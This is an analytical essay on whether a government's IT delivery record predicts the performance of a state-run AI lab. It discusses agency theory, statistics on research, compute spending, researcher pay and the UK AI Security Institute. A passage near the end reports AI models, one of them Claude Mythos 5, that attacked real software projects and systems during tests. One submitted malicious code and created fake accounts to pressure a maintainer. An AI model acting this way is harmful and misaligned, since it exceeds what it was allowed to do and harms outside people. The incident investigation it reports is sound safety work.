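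Wilson's explanation was that public managers cannot keep the money they save, cannot freely hire, fire and buy, and have to pursue goals that others set. A state-run AI lab staffed by civil servants would face all three constraints, so some of what went wrong at other agencies would probably go wrong there too. This is the best argument for a positive correlation between the two records.

The constraints bind some public bodies more than others. Legislatures impose them and could in principle lift them. Wilson doubted that democratic politics would allow this for ordinary agencies, but noted exceptions such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation that is allowed to keep its surplus. How well a state's IT record predicts whether it could run a lab therefore depends partly on the lab's legal form.

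Wilson also thought that agencies differ in kind. In 1989 he sorted them by whether managers can readily observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| Type of agency | Work easy to observe? | Results easy to observe? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Training an army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | Fighting a war |
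| Coping | No | No | Teaching in schools |

Running a benefits system is the work of a production agency, because managers can count the claims that staff process and check whether the payments were right. A frontier lab looks more like a craft agency. Managers can't tell by watching whether a researcher's month of failed experiments was wasted, but they can test the finished model against rivals' models. Some of a lab's work is closer to coping, because the results are hard to observe as well. For example, researchers may be trying to make a model behave well in situations that no test covers.

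However, the IT record is mostly about building systems, which is less like production than running them is. Building HealthCare.gov resembled a craft task, because its managers could not judge their contractors' code but found out on launch day whether it worked. Wilson's types therefore separate an AI lab quite clearly from a benefits office, but much less clearly from the project that builds the office's software. This helps the doubters a little, because if governments are bad at managing work they cannot see, they may be bad at it in both labs and software projects.

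The types also suggest how a failure could spread. Van de Walle (2014), in *Building Resilience in Public Organizations*, points out that very few public bodies are production agencies, yet reformers tend to manage all of them as if they were, with tight procedures and detailed records. These methods make routine work efficient but leave little room for improvisation. The argument is theoretical and comes without new data, but if it is right, a government could damage a research lab by managing it like a claims office, even if the two tasks have nothing else in common.

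### How much agencies of one state differ

Several studies have measured how much capacity varies within a single government. In the United States, *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, 2018) estimated workforce skill at 159 agencies using a 2014 survey of senior federal officials. A random part of the sample rated the skill of agencies' workforces from 1 to 5, and a statistical model adjusted for some raters being harsher than others.

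The differences were large. Officials across government rated the Federal Reserve and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research, among the most skilled agencies. They rated the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, among the least skilled. The NIH is in the same department as CMS, the agency behind HealthCare.gov, and Congress funds them both.

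These ratings are opinions about staff and don't measure results. Officials may rate economists and scientists highly because of their degrees, and only 24% of those invited responded to the survey. But the people Richardson and colleagues surveyed deal with federal agencies for a living, and they clearly thought skill varied across the government.

Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor used personnel records on 326,000 civil servants, instead of opinions, to assess Brazil's 95 most important federal agencies, as they explained in Good Authority in 2016. They measured capacity by the share of staff in expert careers, the length of those careers, average pay and the number of staff borrowed from other agencies. They measured political autonomy from officials' party memberships. The central bank, the foreign ministry and the securities regulator were "islands of excellence" with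 well-paid career staff and little party interference. The ministries of cities and sports, which presidents often used to reward coalition partners, were weak in both capacity and autonomy.

One of the weak agencies in the Brazilian study was the Joaquim Nabuco Foundation, which does educational research. The study associated moving from the foundation's level of capacity to that of the anti-corruption office with half as many media reports of corruption. The foundation's weakness is a reason not to assume that a government lab would do well because it does research. In Brazil, expert careers and distance from party politics mattered, and a state-run AI lab might have either, both or neither.

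McDonnell (2020) argues in *Patchwork Leviathan* that weak states contain such islands, a few highly effective organisations, because skilled people and resources have clustered in those organisations, and that the same people and resources would achieve little if spread across the whole state. The book draws on nearly two years of fieldwork in West Africa and on historical cases from Kenya, Brazil and China. An earlier article by McDonnell, which the Kellogg Institute summarises, includes a comparison with the 19th-century United States, so the pattern may not be confined to poor countries. McDonnell set out to explain successes, so the cases show that islands are possible but not how often attempts to create them work.

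*Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (Gingerich, 2012) comes closest to the question of prediction. Gingerich surveyed about 2,900 public employees at 30 institutions in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile, whose public administrations have very different reputations. Agencies within a country often differed more than the countries' public sectors did as a whole. A country's reputation was also a poor guide to how its agencies compared with agencies doing the same job in the other two countries.

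All this is strong evidence against treating "the government" as a single performer, but the IT record could still predict lab performance. Suppose every state were worse at software than at research by the same margin. Agencies within each state would differ widely, but the states with the best software would also have the best research, so one record would predict the other perfectly. Measuring how well the IT record predicts lab performance would require scoring many organisations on both.

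### A worked example

Nobody has measured that correlation, and there are too few state-run AI labs to measure it. The numbers in this example are therefore invented, but the example still shows how much the prediction depends on the strength of the correlation.

Suppose a large group of organisations, public and private, have each delivered IT systems and run an AI lab, and each is scored on both, in standard deviations from the group's average. If the scores follow bell curves and the correlation between them is r, a government whose IT record is one standard deviation below average (worse than about five in six of the others) has an expected lab score of −r. Its actual score could be well above or below that, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that its lab reaches a given level t is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (t + r)/√(1 − r²).

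| Correlation (r) | Expected lab score | Chance of at least average performance | Chance of two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 42% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 23% | 0.06% |

With a weak link of 0.2, the bad IT record lowers the chance of an average lab from 50% to 42%, so a government that wanted a competent lab would have little reason to give up. The same link nearly halves the chance of an outstanding lab, because a small downward shift in a bell curve removes a large share of its upper tail. With a link of 0.6, the chance of an average lab roughly halves, and the chance of an outstanding one falls by a factor of about 40.

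So the IT record matters more if the lab is meant to overtake the leading companies than if it is meant to supply universities and agencies with a decent public model. But almost any lab would be unlikely to take the lead. Even if IT records had no link to lab performance, the chance in this example would be only 2.3%. And if lab performance has a fatter tail than a bell curve, as IT costs do, a bad record would lower that chance by less than the table suggests.

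The example changes again if forecasters have a second, closer record to go on. Suppose that an organisation's record in public research correlates 0.6 with lab performance, that its IT record correlates 0.3, and that the two records correlate 0.4 with each other. The best forecast is then a weighted sum of the two scores:

- weight on the IT record: (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.07
- weight on the research record: (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

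Most of the predictive information in the IT record is also in the research record, so adding the IT record only raises the share of variation in lab performance that the forecast explains from 36% to 36.4%. If a government is one standard deviation below average at IT and one above at research, the IT record alone predicts that its lab will perform 0.3 standard deviations below average. The two records together predict 0.5 above.

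This also assumes that the research record is a much better predictor. If it correlates only 0.4 with lab performance, the weights become 0.17 for the IT record and 0.33 for the research record, so the IT record should again count substantially in the forecast. The correlation could easily be that low, because public research programmes that resemble a frontier lab are few and hard to score, and even a relevant record predicts badly if forecasters measure it badly.

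## How does machine learning research differ from delivering a public service?

The more machine learning research has in common with delivering a public service, the better a state's IT record predicts how a state-run AI lab would perform. Following one example of each from beginning to end makes them easier to compare.

### From a statute to a launch date

Suppose a legislature creates a housing subsidy for households below a certain income, starting on January 1 two years from now. Officials first have to settle cases the law left open, such as a couple who separate mid-year. The rules then determine the correct answer for every applicant, as with HealthCare.gov, and the agency hires a contractor to build the system.

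The contractor has to connect the new software to databases that other agencies built decades ago for other purposes. For example, the tax agency might record yearly income, while the subsidy depends on monthly income. Each connection can also break. If an application needs ten systems, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, all ten work at once only about 90% of the time.

Testers enter data for made-up households, check the system's decisions against the rules and simulate heavy traffic. On January 1 the agency opens the system to everyone entitled to the subsidy. It may be able to try the system in one region first, but it can't turn eligible people away because the software isn't ready. After that, the system should apply the same rules for years, until the law changes.

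### From a hunch to the next model

Work on a new AI model starts with a guess. A researcher may suspect, for example, that a model would learn more from the same compute if it saw its training data in a different order. The team trains small models with and without the change and compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

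An improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. Loss tends to fall as a power law when compute grows, but different methods can follow different curves. Suppose the old method's loss is 3.0 × C^−0.050 and the new method's is 2.9 × C^−0.045, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest experiment. (These numbers are invented.)

| Compute (C) | New method's loss compared with the old |
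|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% lower |
| 10 | 2.2% lower |
| 100 | 1.1% lower |
| 1,000 | about the same |
| 10,000 | 1.2% higher |

A team that tested the method only at the smallest size would adopt it and make its large model worse. If the team tested the first three sizes, it would see the advantage shrink by about the same amount each time and could predict that it would vanish. Labs therefore run a series of experiments of increasing size before they commit to a large run.

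The large run can take months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Next, the lab shapes the model's behaviour through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. Staff then test what the model can do, and within weeks the lab has a new plan.

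Models also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its stock market launch, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. A benefits agency could not complete a system replacement every six months.

John Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that little machine learning research follows a recipe. He recalls teams that chose settings for a training run on instinct, trusted that a trend line would hold, and made critical decisions under extreme time pressure. Nobody could explain why some experiments worked brilliantly, and it took a lot of work to find out why some ordinary training runs disappointed.

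Much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't fully write it down. A lab can't hand its researchers' judgment to a contractor the way an agency can hand over its eligibility rules. Hallard thinks "the speed at which research insights become the next model" matters most.

This is one insider's account, and Hallard uses it to argue that a government takeover would damage a lab. He may overstate how much of the knowledge stays in people's heads. By his own estimate, Chinese labs were only about seven months behind the American leaders in early 2026, so rivals evidently learn or rediscover a lot of it quickly. But his description of constant experimentation fits what is known about how labs use their compute.

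### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. The finding is still fairly robust. Even if GPT-4.5 had used the most chips for the longest time at the highest price that Epoch AI considered plausible, its final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total.

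Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these figures to extend Epoch AI's estimate.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
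| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending.

Newer figures for OpenAI are less detailed, but they suggest that experiments and other research still took most of the money in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year, while the final training run for GPT-5, released the same year, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

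A lab that only wants to follow the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. Its work would look more like an ordinary project with a known goal. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found weak evidence at best. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If the pattern is real, the IT record is more relevant to a state that wants a decent public model than to one that wants the best model in the world.

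### What cost and schedule can measure

Cost and schedule are sound measures of the housing subsidy system because the law specifies what the finished system must do. If the system's decisions are right, the main things left to judge are when it opened and how much it cost. A late launch leaves families without money they are owed, and an overspend usually buys them nothing extra. These measures are only sound if someone checks that the system works, which governments often fail to do.

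These measures can rank AI labs in the wrong order. One lab might train a model on time and within budget, but the model is worse than every rival's. Another might abandon three plans, spend twice what it expected and produce the best model. The first lab has the better cost overrun ratio. The abandoned plans also count against the second lab, although a good lab should drop a bad idea after a few small experiments.

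A lab still has to care about money and time. Hallard notes that labs have signed compute contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, so a long run of failures could ruin a lab. Time matters because rivals keep improving, and Hallard thinks a model can lose its place at the frontier within three months. But a lab can meet every deadline in its plan and still fall behind. A government that owned a lab would do better to set an overall budget and compare the lab's models with its rivals' every few months than to approve each project against a forecast.

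Hallard predicts that a government could easily see benchmark scores, compliance checklists and audit trails, but would struggle to see how fast a lab learns or who is likely to be ahead in six months. Officials would also be tempted to rely on cost and schedule, because these are easy to see.

### Worst failures and best results

People judge a public service largely by its worst failures. HealthCare.gov got little credit for the parts that worked while its account system kept visitors out. Research is judged more by its best results, because a lab can discard 99 failed experiments and build its next model on the one that worked.

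To quantify the difference, suppose the quality of each attempt follows a bell curve with average μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The expected best of n attempts is μ + σ × m(n), and the expected worst is μ − σ × m(n), where m(n) is 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. If the average is zero, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 doubles the expected best, from 1.54 to 3.08 for 10 attempts and from 2.51 to 5.02 for 100, and makes the expected worst twice as bad.

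Now suppose managers add a control, such as a committee that must approve all work in advance. The control raises the average by 0.3 by removing some careless work, but it also halves the spread by rejecting unusual ideas.

| | Average | Spread | Expected worst of 100 | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the committee | 0 | 1 | −2.51 | 2.51 |
| With the committee | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 1.55 |

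This is a great success for a service because the worst failure is much less severe, but it damages a research lab about as much as cancelling 90 of the 100 experiments would, even though the average experiment has improved. The committee would have to raise the average by about 1.25 to make up for the lost spread.

Delay can do even more damage, because experiments build on each other. Suppose a lab runs its 100 experiments in ten rounds of ten and starts each round from the best result of the previous one. If the gains add up and the spread stays the same, the expected total is 10 × 1.54, or 15.4, compared with 2.51 for running all 100 at once. Real gains would shrink as the easy ideas ran out, but the example shows why Hallard puts so much weight on speed. If approvals doubled the length of each round, the lab would finish only five rounds in the same time, and its expected gain would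 fall to 7.7.

However, a wide spread of results helps only if the lab can tell which result is best. If its tests correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the experiment that looks best out of 100 has an expected true quality 1.25 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 if the tests were perfect. Controls that make tests more reliable can therefore greatly help research. Controls that limit what researchers may try or make them wait are more worrying.

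A final training run is different because the lab makes one very expensive attempt and can't pick the best of many. A wider spread of outcomes therefore brings no expected benefit. Strict checks make sense at that stage, much as they do before a public launch.

Adam Mastroianni draws a similar distinction in Experimental History's *Science is a strong-link problem*. Overall quality depends on the worst parts in a weak-link problem and on the best in a strong-link problem. A car with excellent spark plugs still won't run if the transmission is broken, whereas people can listen to the best music and ignore the rest. He argues that science is a strong-link problem, but that peer review and competitive grants treat it as a weak-link one. Reviewers who try to keep out bad work also reject novel and risky work, including some that would have been the best.

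The argument is consistent with the calculation, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Mastroianni quotes several Nobel laureates who doubt they could have had the same careers today. Their doubts don't show how much good research the controls have prevented or how much money the controls have saved.

Some readers disagreed with the distinction. One, who uses research papers at work, replied that the average quality of research matters too, because people base everyday decisions on ordinary studies. Another pointed to Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, a single bad result that did enormous harm. This second objection is important for AI because, although a lab can ignore a failed experiment, it can't ignore a serious flaw in a model it has released to the public.

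### The delivery work inside a lab

A frontier lab also does a lot of work familiar to anyone who runs a large IT system. Its data pipelines collect, clean and supply training data, and a mistake in one can spoil an expensive run. It also has to keep thousands of chips working together. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would lose one about every 53 minutes. Engineers therefore have to save the model's progress regularly and replace failed parts quickly.

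Security is a weak-link problem. A single careless employee or badly protected account may be enough to let someone steal a model's parameters, which would give them the model.

The most visible delivery work is serving users. OpenAI had about one billion of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving them and R&D. Anthropic leaned more towards research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

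Research and service also compete for the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A state-run AI lab could reduce this conflict by not serving the public, but that might harm its research. Hallard says labs use people's preferences, corrections and unusual requests to train the next model, so a lab with few users would have less to learn from. Not serving the public would also defeat the purpose of most proposals for a public model.

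Hallard also says the daily work at frontier labs is "overwhelmingly software development". This is the best evidence for treating a lab as a software project, and it weakens the claim that AI research has nothing to do with ordinary IT. Hallard thinks better software tools help determine who leads, because they speed up work on the next model.

But the software is produced differently. A lab's engineers mostly write tools for colleagues, who can complain the same day if something breaks. A lab can also usually release a product to a few users first, limit its use, or postpone it. The managers of HealthCare.gov had, or believed they had, much less freedom. A state-run AI lab would share the problems in the IT record mainly if the government made it work with contractors, fixed requirements and immovable launch dates.

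### Safety and the worst case

Safety limits how far a lab can focus on its best results. If a billion people each sent a model one request a day, and it gave dangerous help in one case in ten million, it would give 100 dangerous answers a day. A model that behaves excellently on average can still do unacceptable things in rare cases, so releasing it calls for the same caution as launching a benefits system.

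Making models safe is still a research problem. Nobody has a complete method, so safety researchers need to try unusual ideas and throw away most of them. The same team may therefore need a lot of freedom while it looks for a method and very strict checks once the lab relies on that method.

One way to combine the two is to put controls at particular thresholds. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Such a rule would let researchers run many small experiments below the limit but stop them before the steps that could do the most harm. It would be less useful if smaller experiments could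 also be dangerous.

### Which parts resemble the IT record

| Part of a lab | What success depends on | Similarity to government IT work |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Few failures, enough capacity | High |
| Data pipelines and chip clusters | Reliability and speed | High, though the users are colleagues |
| Security | The weakest point | High |
| Final training run | One expensive attempt going well | Moderate: it needs careful execution, but nobody knows the result in advance |
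| Deciding whether to release a model | The worst behaviour | Moderate: the caution is similar, but no rulebook gives the right answer |
| Small experiments | The best result and the speed of learning | Low |

How much of a lab resembles government IT depends on whether one counts compute spending or working hours. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to serving users and 7% to final training runs. The remaining two thirds went to experiments and other R&D, most of which has little counterpart in government IT records. If one counts working hours, Hallard's description suggests that much more of the lab would look familiar to a software manager.

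A government that is bad at delivery could also damage the research, because every experiment depends on the lab's data and computing systems. If poor systems cut the experiments in each round from ten to five, the expected gain per round would fall by about a quarter, from 1.54 to 1.16. If they doubled the time each round took, the lab would progress half as fast. The IT record is therefore some evidence about a lab's research too, to the extent that the state's weaknesses in delivery would slow its researchers.

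## Can a government recruit and keep elite AI researchers?

Frontier labs and the agencies that build public services such as benefits websites both depend on software engineers, but they run short of different kinds of staff. An agency needs many competent engineers, product managers who decide what to build next, and contract supervisors who can judge a supplier's work. Thousands of people can do each of these jobs well, so if the best candidate turns the agency down, the second-best will probably do nearly as well.

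A frontier lab needs competent engineers, but it also depends on a small group of researchers with the tacit knowledge to plan a large training run, judge which small experiments to trust and drop a bad idea early. A lab's progress depends on its best results, so it loses a lot if it has to replace one of these researchers with someone who is merely good.

### Why small numbers make recruitment harder

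Suppose a state-run AI lab needs at least one proven specialist in each of five areas, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, and only ten suitable people exist in each. If each of them independently accepts an offer with probability p, the chance of covering all five areas is (1 − (1 − p)^10)^5. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance that each person accepts | Chance of covering one area | Chance of covering all five |
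|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 12% |
| 20% | 89% | 57% |
| 30% | 97% | 87% |

If 10% of engineers accepted, an agency that needed 50 and could approach 1,000 would get about 100, more than enough. At the same rate, the lab would probably leave at least one area uncovered. But its chances of covering every area improve very quickly as the job becomes more attractive, so a government can gain a lot from modest changes to its offer.

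In practice, researchers influence each other's decisions. As Lockwood said of government labs, strong researchers want colleagues who perform well, so the first few hires are the hardest and each one makes the next easier. Departures can also lead to more departures. Results are therefore likely to be more extreme than the table suggests, with some public labs attracting a strong group and others hardly anyone.

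### What the US government can pay, and how fast it hires

The General Schedule sets the pay of most professional staff in the US civil service, and it caps basic pay at $197,200 in 2026. *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version of the scale for the Dallas area, shows that employees reach the cap at the eighth of the ten steps in the highest grade, so the last three steps all pay the same.

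Agencies can pay senior scientists somewhat more. The Federal Register (2026) gives a range that starts at $151,661 and ends at $228,000, or at $209,600 in agencies without a certified system for appraising staff. In certified agencies, total pay including bonuses can reach $292,300, the salary of the Vice President. For comparison, cabinet secretaries are on the top level of OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, at $253,100. (OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.)

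The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, roughly five times a federal scientist's maximum total pay. Awards may vary widely between employees, and the stock could lose value, but most people qualified for a senior research post at a frontier lab would still have to take a very large pay cut to join a US agency.

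Hiring is also slow. OPM put the average time to hire a federal employee at 101 days in 2023, against a target of 80. A top secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025. Not every researcher would need one, but a state-run AI lab would have strong reasons to vet anyone who could copy its models. If the clearance process began only after hiring ended, a new researcher would wait nearly a year to start sensitive work. Anthropic makes most of its money from models less than six months old, so by then the lab could have replaced the model it hired the researcher to work on.

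These limits apply to ordinary agencies, but Congress has exempted others. The Federal Reserve, which officials rated among the most skilled agencies, sets its own pay scales. National laboratories run by contractors, such as Oak Ridge, hire staff outside the civil service. A state-run AI lab with either arrangement could pay more, although Congress would probably still object to salaries in the millions.

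### What Meta's money bought

Meta's experience suggests that pay is not the only obstacle to recruiting and keeping elite AI researchers. In 2025, after developers responded coolly to its Llama 4 models, the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. It then made individual researchers some of the largest pay offers in corporate history. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, who was 24, accepted about $250 million over four years. One year of that pay would use nearly three quarters of the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, at $1.30 to the pound.

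Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, first turned down an offer from Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that the offer could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 but was leaving 11 months later. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of open models, in September 2026. The reason for the departure is unclear.

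Meta can still attract people. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI earlier that year. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. Compared with this turnover in the industry, a government that loses a star researcher after two years is not doing badly.

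More than a year after the hiring began, Meta had a new family of models, Muse, but the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. High pay was not enough to put Meta in the lead in that time, even with far more compute than any new public lab is likely to get. Meta might have fallen further behind without the new researchers, and the Muse models may yet improve.

This is only partly reassuring for a government. It supports Lockwood's doubt that money alone attracts and organises a strong research team, which means that things like the mission and good management can make up for some of the difference in pay. But Meta's rivals also pay very well, so the case does not show that a lab could lead while paying its researchers a tenth as much.

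### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has run the clearest test of whether a government can hire machine learning researchers at civil service rates. In 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to build expertise inside the state. That November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff work within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, they had no model to copy because no other country had such a body.

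The government pays technical staff more without changing the civil service's pay scales. They receive an ordinary base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" they can spend freely. The 2025 figures come from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist*, and the 2026 figures come from its later advertisement, *Expression of Interest*.

| Level | Total pay, both years | Base salary, 2025 | Base salary, 2026 |
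|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

At the top level in 2025, the allowance was £76,230, more than half of the total. The government also pays 28.97% of base salary into each employee's pension, worth about another £21,600 at the 2026 rate.

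Base salaries at the top rose by £5,835 between the two advertisements, and the allowance fell by the same amount. New recruits therefore got no increase apart from slightly larger pension payments, while private labs were bidding up researchers' pay. The allowance made the institute's offer much better, but the offer still did not keep up with the market.

The AI Security Institute could afford to pay its technical staff a good deal more. It has more than 100 of them and a budget of £66 million a year. Paying 100 of them the top package would cost about £16.7 million in salaries and pensions, or a quarter of the budget. Doubling the pay of the 20 most valuable people would add only £2.9 million in salaries. The obstacle is more likely political, because ministers would have to defend paying some civil servants far more than the prime minister.

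The AI Security Institute's hiring rules are unusually flexible. It says technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. It can sponsor visas and hire technical staff of almost any nationality, which matters because many researchers in the field work abroad.

However, vetting makes some posts much less open. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A state-run AI lab would probably need more vetting than the institute does, because its staff would handle valuable models every day. It would therefore have to choose more often between the best candidate and one it can clear.

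### Who came, and who left

The institute did attract people whom private labs had hired. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Other leaders came from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people earned at most a small fraction of what Meta was offering its star recruits.

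Irving explained the move in *Why I joined AISI*, arguing that coordination on AI is important and gets too few resources. People often asked about the decision because they were considering a similar move. The institute can also offer early access to companies' unreleased models, a direct line to the prime minister's office and freedom to do research "without product pressure", a combination few private employers can match for someone worried about the effects of AI.

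Keeping senior people has been harder:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left in August 2024 after two years as a government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- By November 2026 the institute listed Irving as its former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as its former research director.
- Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
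- In October the AI Security Institute was inviting people to express interest in the post of research director.

The organisation's head also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had written *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the organisation's directors.

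Most of the best-known technical leaders had therefore left or reduced their roles within about three years. This is a weakness, since a lab loses tacit knowledge when its people leave. But companies lose researchers quickly too. Metz changed employers three times in about two years, and Tulloch left Meta in less than one, despite its money. The institute also kept working through these changes. Turnover figures for its ordinary researchers would be better evidence than a few well-known cases, but none have been published.

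### What the researchers produced

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after companies release them, and studies how to prevent misuse and keep AI systems under human control. Its staff wrote Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models. The institute has also published a large study in the journal Science of how chatbots persuade people. It also compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of models that companies keep private. The leading open models matched private ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

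This is respectable research on frontier models, and it is evidence that civil servants can do machine learning. Companies also give the institute early access, which suggests that they take its staff seriously, though they also have political reasons to cooperate with the British government.

The institute has made at least one serious mistake. In July 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

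The leading companies made mistakes similar to this one, which a critic might see as another failed government IT project. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that the company had wrongly connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The incidents suggest that even the best-paid teams had not learned to contain such tests, and they are poor evidence that the public sector is worse at it.

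The institute also investigated the failure carefully, replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Attacks did not become less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This result is useful to anyone who relies on a model's stated views to predict its behaviour.

### What the institute leaves untested

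The institute evaluates frontier models but does not train them. Its researchers need to understand a finished model very well, but they don't have to decide how to spend billions of dollars of compute on the next one. The institute also hasn't had to coordinate the thousands of people who work at a leading lab. Its annual budget is less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

The institute's appeal may not carry over to a state-run AI lab either. Some researchers accept lower pay because they want to make AI safer and think the institute is one of the best places to do it. The institute also promises them freedom from pressure to ship products, but a state-run lab that raced private companies would put them under that pressure. Some might still join out of patriotism, or because they trust a democratic government more than a company, but the institute's recruitment does not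 show how many would.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind share unreleased models with the institute because it helps them find flaws. They would have little reason to continue if the institute became a competitor.

Public funding and an important subject don't guarantee a lab's success, even in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 as the national centre for AI research, lost a number of senior staff in 2025 as the government pushed it towards defence work. According to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, both the staff who complained and the technology secretary wanted new leaders. Researchers who join a public lab for its mission have good reason to leave if a minister changes it.

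### The American counterpart

The United States has many more frontier researchers than Britain, but its equivalent body has been weaker and less stable. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted it in mass firings of probationary staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Probationary staff are recent hires with little job protection, so such cuts hit a new organisation especially hard.

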